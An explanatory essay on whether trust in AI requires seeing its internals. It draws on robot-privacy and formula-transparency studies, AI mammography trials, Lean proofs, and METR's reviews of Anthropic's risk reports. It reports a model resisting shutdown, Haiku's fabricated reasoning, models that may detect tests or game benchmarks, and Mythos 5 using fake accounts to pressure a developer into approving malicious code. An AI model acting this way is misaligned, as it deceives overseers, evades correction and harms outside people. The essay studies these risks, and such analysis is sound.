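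Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Nanda's team investigated a model that resisted being shut down while it was working through maths problems. They first read its visible reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer, which suggested that the model thought it was supposed to finish the problems first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, it stopped resisting, and they ended the project without using any interpretability tools.

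A model's visible reasoning is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model can use the reasoning to reach its answer. But visible reasoning can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find a cosine and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. Haiku wrote down 0.8 for the cosine as if it had calculated it. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5.

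Nanda told Wiblin that being able to read models' reasoning in English was extraordinarily convenient, but also "very fragile". *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that visible reasoning has since become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. This strengthens Amodei's case for urgency, although it doesn't make his scan easier to build.

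## Whether trust has to wait for a view inside

*Never Trust Anything That Can Think for Itself, if You Can't Control Its Privacy Settings* (Stapels, Penner and colleagues, 2023), an academic paper about robots, borrows the warning but changes its second half. A setting that keeps recordings off the internet is easy to understand, whereas few people could make sense of a robot's brain if they saw it.

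### A robot with privacy settings

The robot in the study was VIVA, a home companion still in development. Participants never met it. They filled in an online questionnaire, where they saw a picture of VIVA and read that it could hold simple conversations, recognise emotions and move around on its own.

In the first experiment, one group read about a strict version of the robot that stored its data locally and went online only on request. The other group read about a lenient version that uploaded everything to a cloud and stayed online permanently. The 128 participants, mostly students, then rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 3.87 for the strict robot and 3.38 for the lenient one. The gap was wider for how intimate a conversation people would allow, at 3.71 against 2.58. People weren't significantly fonder of the strict robot or keener to meet it.

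The second experiment, with 192 people, tests the idea in the paper's title. One group chose VIVA's settings, while the other got a fixed middle option. Trust was almost the same, at 3.84 with a choice and 3.88 without. But people who had chosen the settings were willing to let a conversation become somewhat more intimate (3.37 against 2.96). They also liked the robot a little more, although that result passes the usual statistical threshold only because the researchers used a one-sided test. Control seems to have made people more willing to confide in the robot without making them trust it more.

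The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a choice, because people who could choose also ended up with different robots. Only 24 of the 98 kept all their data on the device, and the researchers suspect that many gave up some privacy to get more features.

The study also can't show what people would tell a real robot after living with it for a year. Participants imagined a robot and predicted their own behaviour, just after reading a description that drew their attention to privacy. Warranted trust is reliance supported by evidence that a thing will do what is expected of it. The study instead measured how much trust people felt, which can be high without that evidence, as when Ginny trusted the diary, which she would probably have rated highly on all of these scales.

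### When people can see the workings

If trust should depend on seeing inside, people who can see how a program works should be better at judging when to rely on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, running four experiments with 3,800 people and using a program far simpler than a neural network.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that added, among other things, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the two groups' estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the formula.

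The formula priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high because it ignored whether the number of bathrooms made sense for the number of bedrooms. A careful reader of the formula could spot this flaw, but in the first experiment people who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who had the black box. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices more familiar to most Americans. On ordinary apartments, people followed a simple visible formula no more closely than a complicated hidden one, even though they would have done better by accepting the predictions.

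The numbers probably distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so this warning helped more than the formula did.

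The study partly supports Arthur, though. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trick apartments by looking at how much the formula added to the price for bathrooms. Seeing inside therefore helped them find ways the model could fail, even though it hurt participants who were pricing one apartment after another. Experts using a model in their own field might do better than these participants, who were members of the public.

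Chatbot users have no short formula to read, so they usually get an explanation in words. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong.

Explanations help with this a little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study from November, adding them raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one form of AI advice and 3.8 points for another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be chance. So the improvement must have come from people accepting more of the good advice, which is useful but would not have helped Ginny, who needed to reject bad advice.

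Explanations can also do harm. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier work in which people believed plausible-sounding explanations without examining them closely. This is a particular problem with explanations like Haiku's story about carrying the 1.

### People are black boxes too

The main objection to the warning is that people rely on one another all the time without seeing inside each other's heads. Passengers don't ask to see how a pilot's brain works, and they couldn't tell from a brain scan whether to trust the pilot.

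Petter Holme's *Human black boxes* describes a soccer coach who has watched more than 10,000 hours of the game and has a good sense of what is happening on the pitch, but may not be able to put it into simple words. Holme thinks it would be wrong to say the coach doesn't understand soccer, and he wonders whether humans are even more of a black box than AI. In one respect they clearly are, because researchers have far better access to a neural network than to a brain, as Nanda noted.

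Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, argued in *Science* in 2019 that black boxes are worth using when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, or when they give the best results available. This seems right to me, but it leaves open how anyone finds out that the results are good.

With people, there are several ways to find out. Passengers know that the pilot is on the same plane and wants to land safely. They can also assume that the pilot's mind works roughly like their own, so they can safely make many small inferences. If a woman says she carried the 1 when adding two numbers, she probably did, because people learn to add that way. Haiku also said it had carried the 1, but it had apparently used a different method.

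A pilot also has a record of flights and examinations and is still the person who earned it, while a new AI model has no such record. Its predecessor may have one, but the company has trained the new model differently and may replace it within months.

Accountability also gives people some reason to trust a pilot whose character they know nothing about, because a reckless pilot can lose a licence or go to prison. Nobody can punish a chatbot in this way. People can sue the company, as eight states have done with OpenAI, but outsiders need evidence to hold a company to account, and the company often controls that evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions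 about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

So the comparison with pilots shows that people can have good reason to trust something without seeing inside it, provided that somebody has gathered other evidence. That alone doesn't mean people should trust AI.

### Evidence from outside the box

Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a good example of evidence gathered this way. Two radiologists normally read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or screening with AI support. The AI program gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence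 model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detection didn't come from more false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% less reading in the AI group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

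The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers that appear between screenings, since a program could look good by finding extra harmless cancers while missing dangerous ones. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did, because the largest increase compatible with their data was 18%.

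The researchers compared what happened to two large groups of women, and they didn't need to know why the program gave a particular scan a 10. Doctors learn to trust many drugs the same way, before they understand how the drugs work.

The evidence supports radiologists working with the program, not the program alone, and Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* points out that these radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The evidence also covers only one version of the program. In a later comparison, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the version in the trial, but a hospital can't assume that every update will be an improvement.

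Hospitals that rely on an AI system have to keep checking it, because conditions can change even when the program doesn't. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites. The system had done well on 115,973 older mammograms, but the new cases differed enough that its threshold for flagging a scan needed adjusting.

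Mathematics allows a stronger kind of check. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the conjecture that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. The proof is written in Lean, a language that spells out each step so that a program can check whether it follows from accepted rules and earlier results. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

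You still have to know what Lean checked. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the checked theorem gives one counterexample, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. Somebody also has to read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the original problem, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

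This reading takes time. In October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, 42% of it with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet compared the formal statements with the original problems, and that OpenAI had published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Mathematicians might want to see more of how the model worked to learn from it, but they don't need that to know that a checked proof is valid.

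Both cases are favourable to the objection, because doctors eventually find out whether a woman had cancer and Lean can check a proof line by line. It is much harder to say what would count as a complete check on a model that works for days inside a company's computer systems.

### When the stakes change

Anthropic tried to make a case for trusting its own models in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. One section concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the misalignment that remains.

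Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

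Doctors can trust the mammography program because of what it does well, whereas METR was reassured by what Anthropic's models couldn't do. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and their limits are already hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the tests couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Using other evidence as well, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

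In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

More tests by Anthropic would support trust in a model only if the model would behave in much the same way outside them. There is no apparent reason why a mammography program would read scans differently during a trial, but a more general model may be able to detect that it is being tested, and may have learned to behave better during tests.

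Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that a model behaves well everywhere and a 10% chance that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it would recognise every test, it would pass them all in either case, so a thousand clean results should leave your estimate at 10%. If it would instead fail to recognise one test in a hundred, and misbehave in that one, a hundred clean results would lower the 10% to about 4%, and a thousand would bring it close to zero. Running more tests therefore helps only if the model sometimes mistakes a test for real use.

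Testing is harder when the stakes are high. A model might behave well in ordinary work, whether or not it is being tested, and misbehave only if it had a real chance to gain control of something important. Researchers can't safely give it that chance, so they have to use simulations, which a capable model may recognize as simulations. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem when it lists the limits of its argument, which include that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

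Training can also make tests of a model's behavior unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

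A real incident has already led to a dispute of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

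Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and the institute investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. The good behaviour fits both explanations, but only better training is a reason to trust the models more. Looking inside the models might help decide between the explanations, as it did with Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test.
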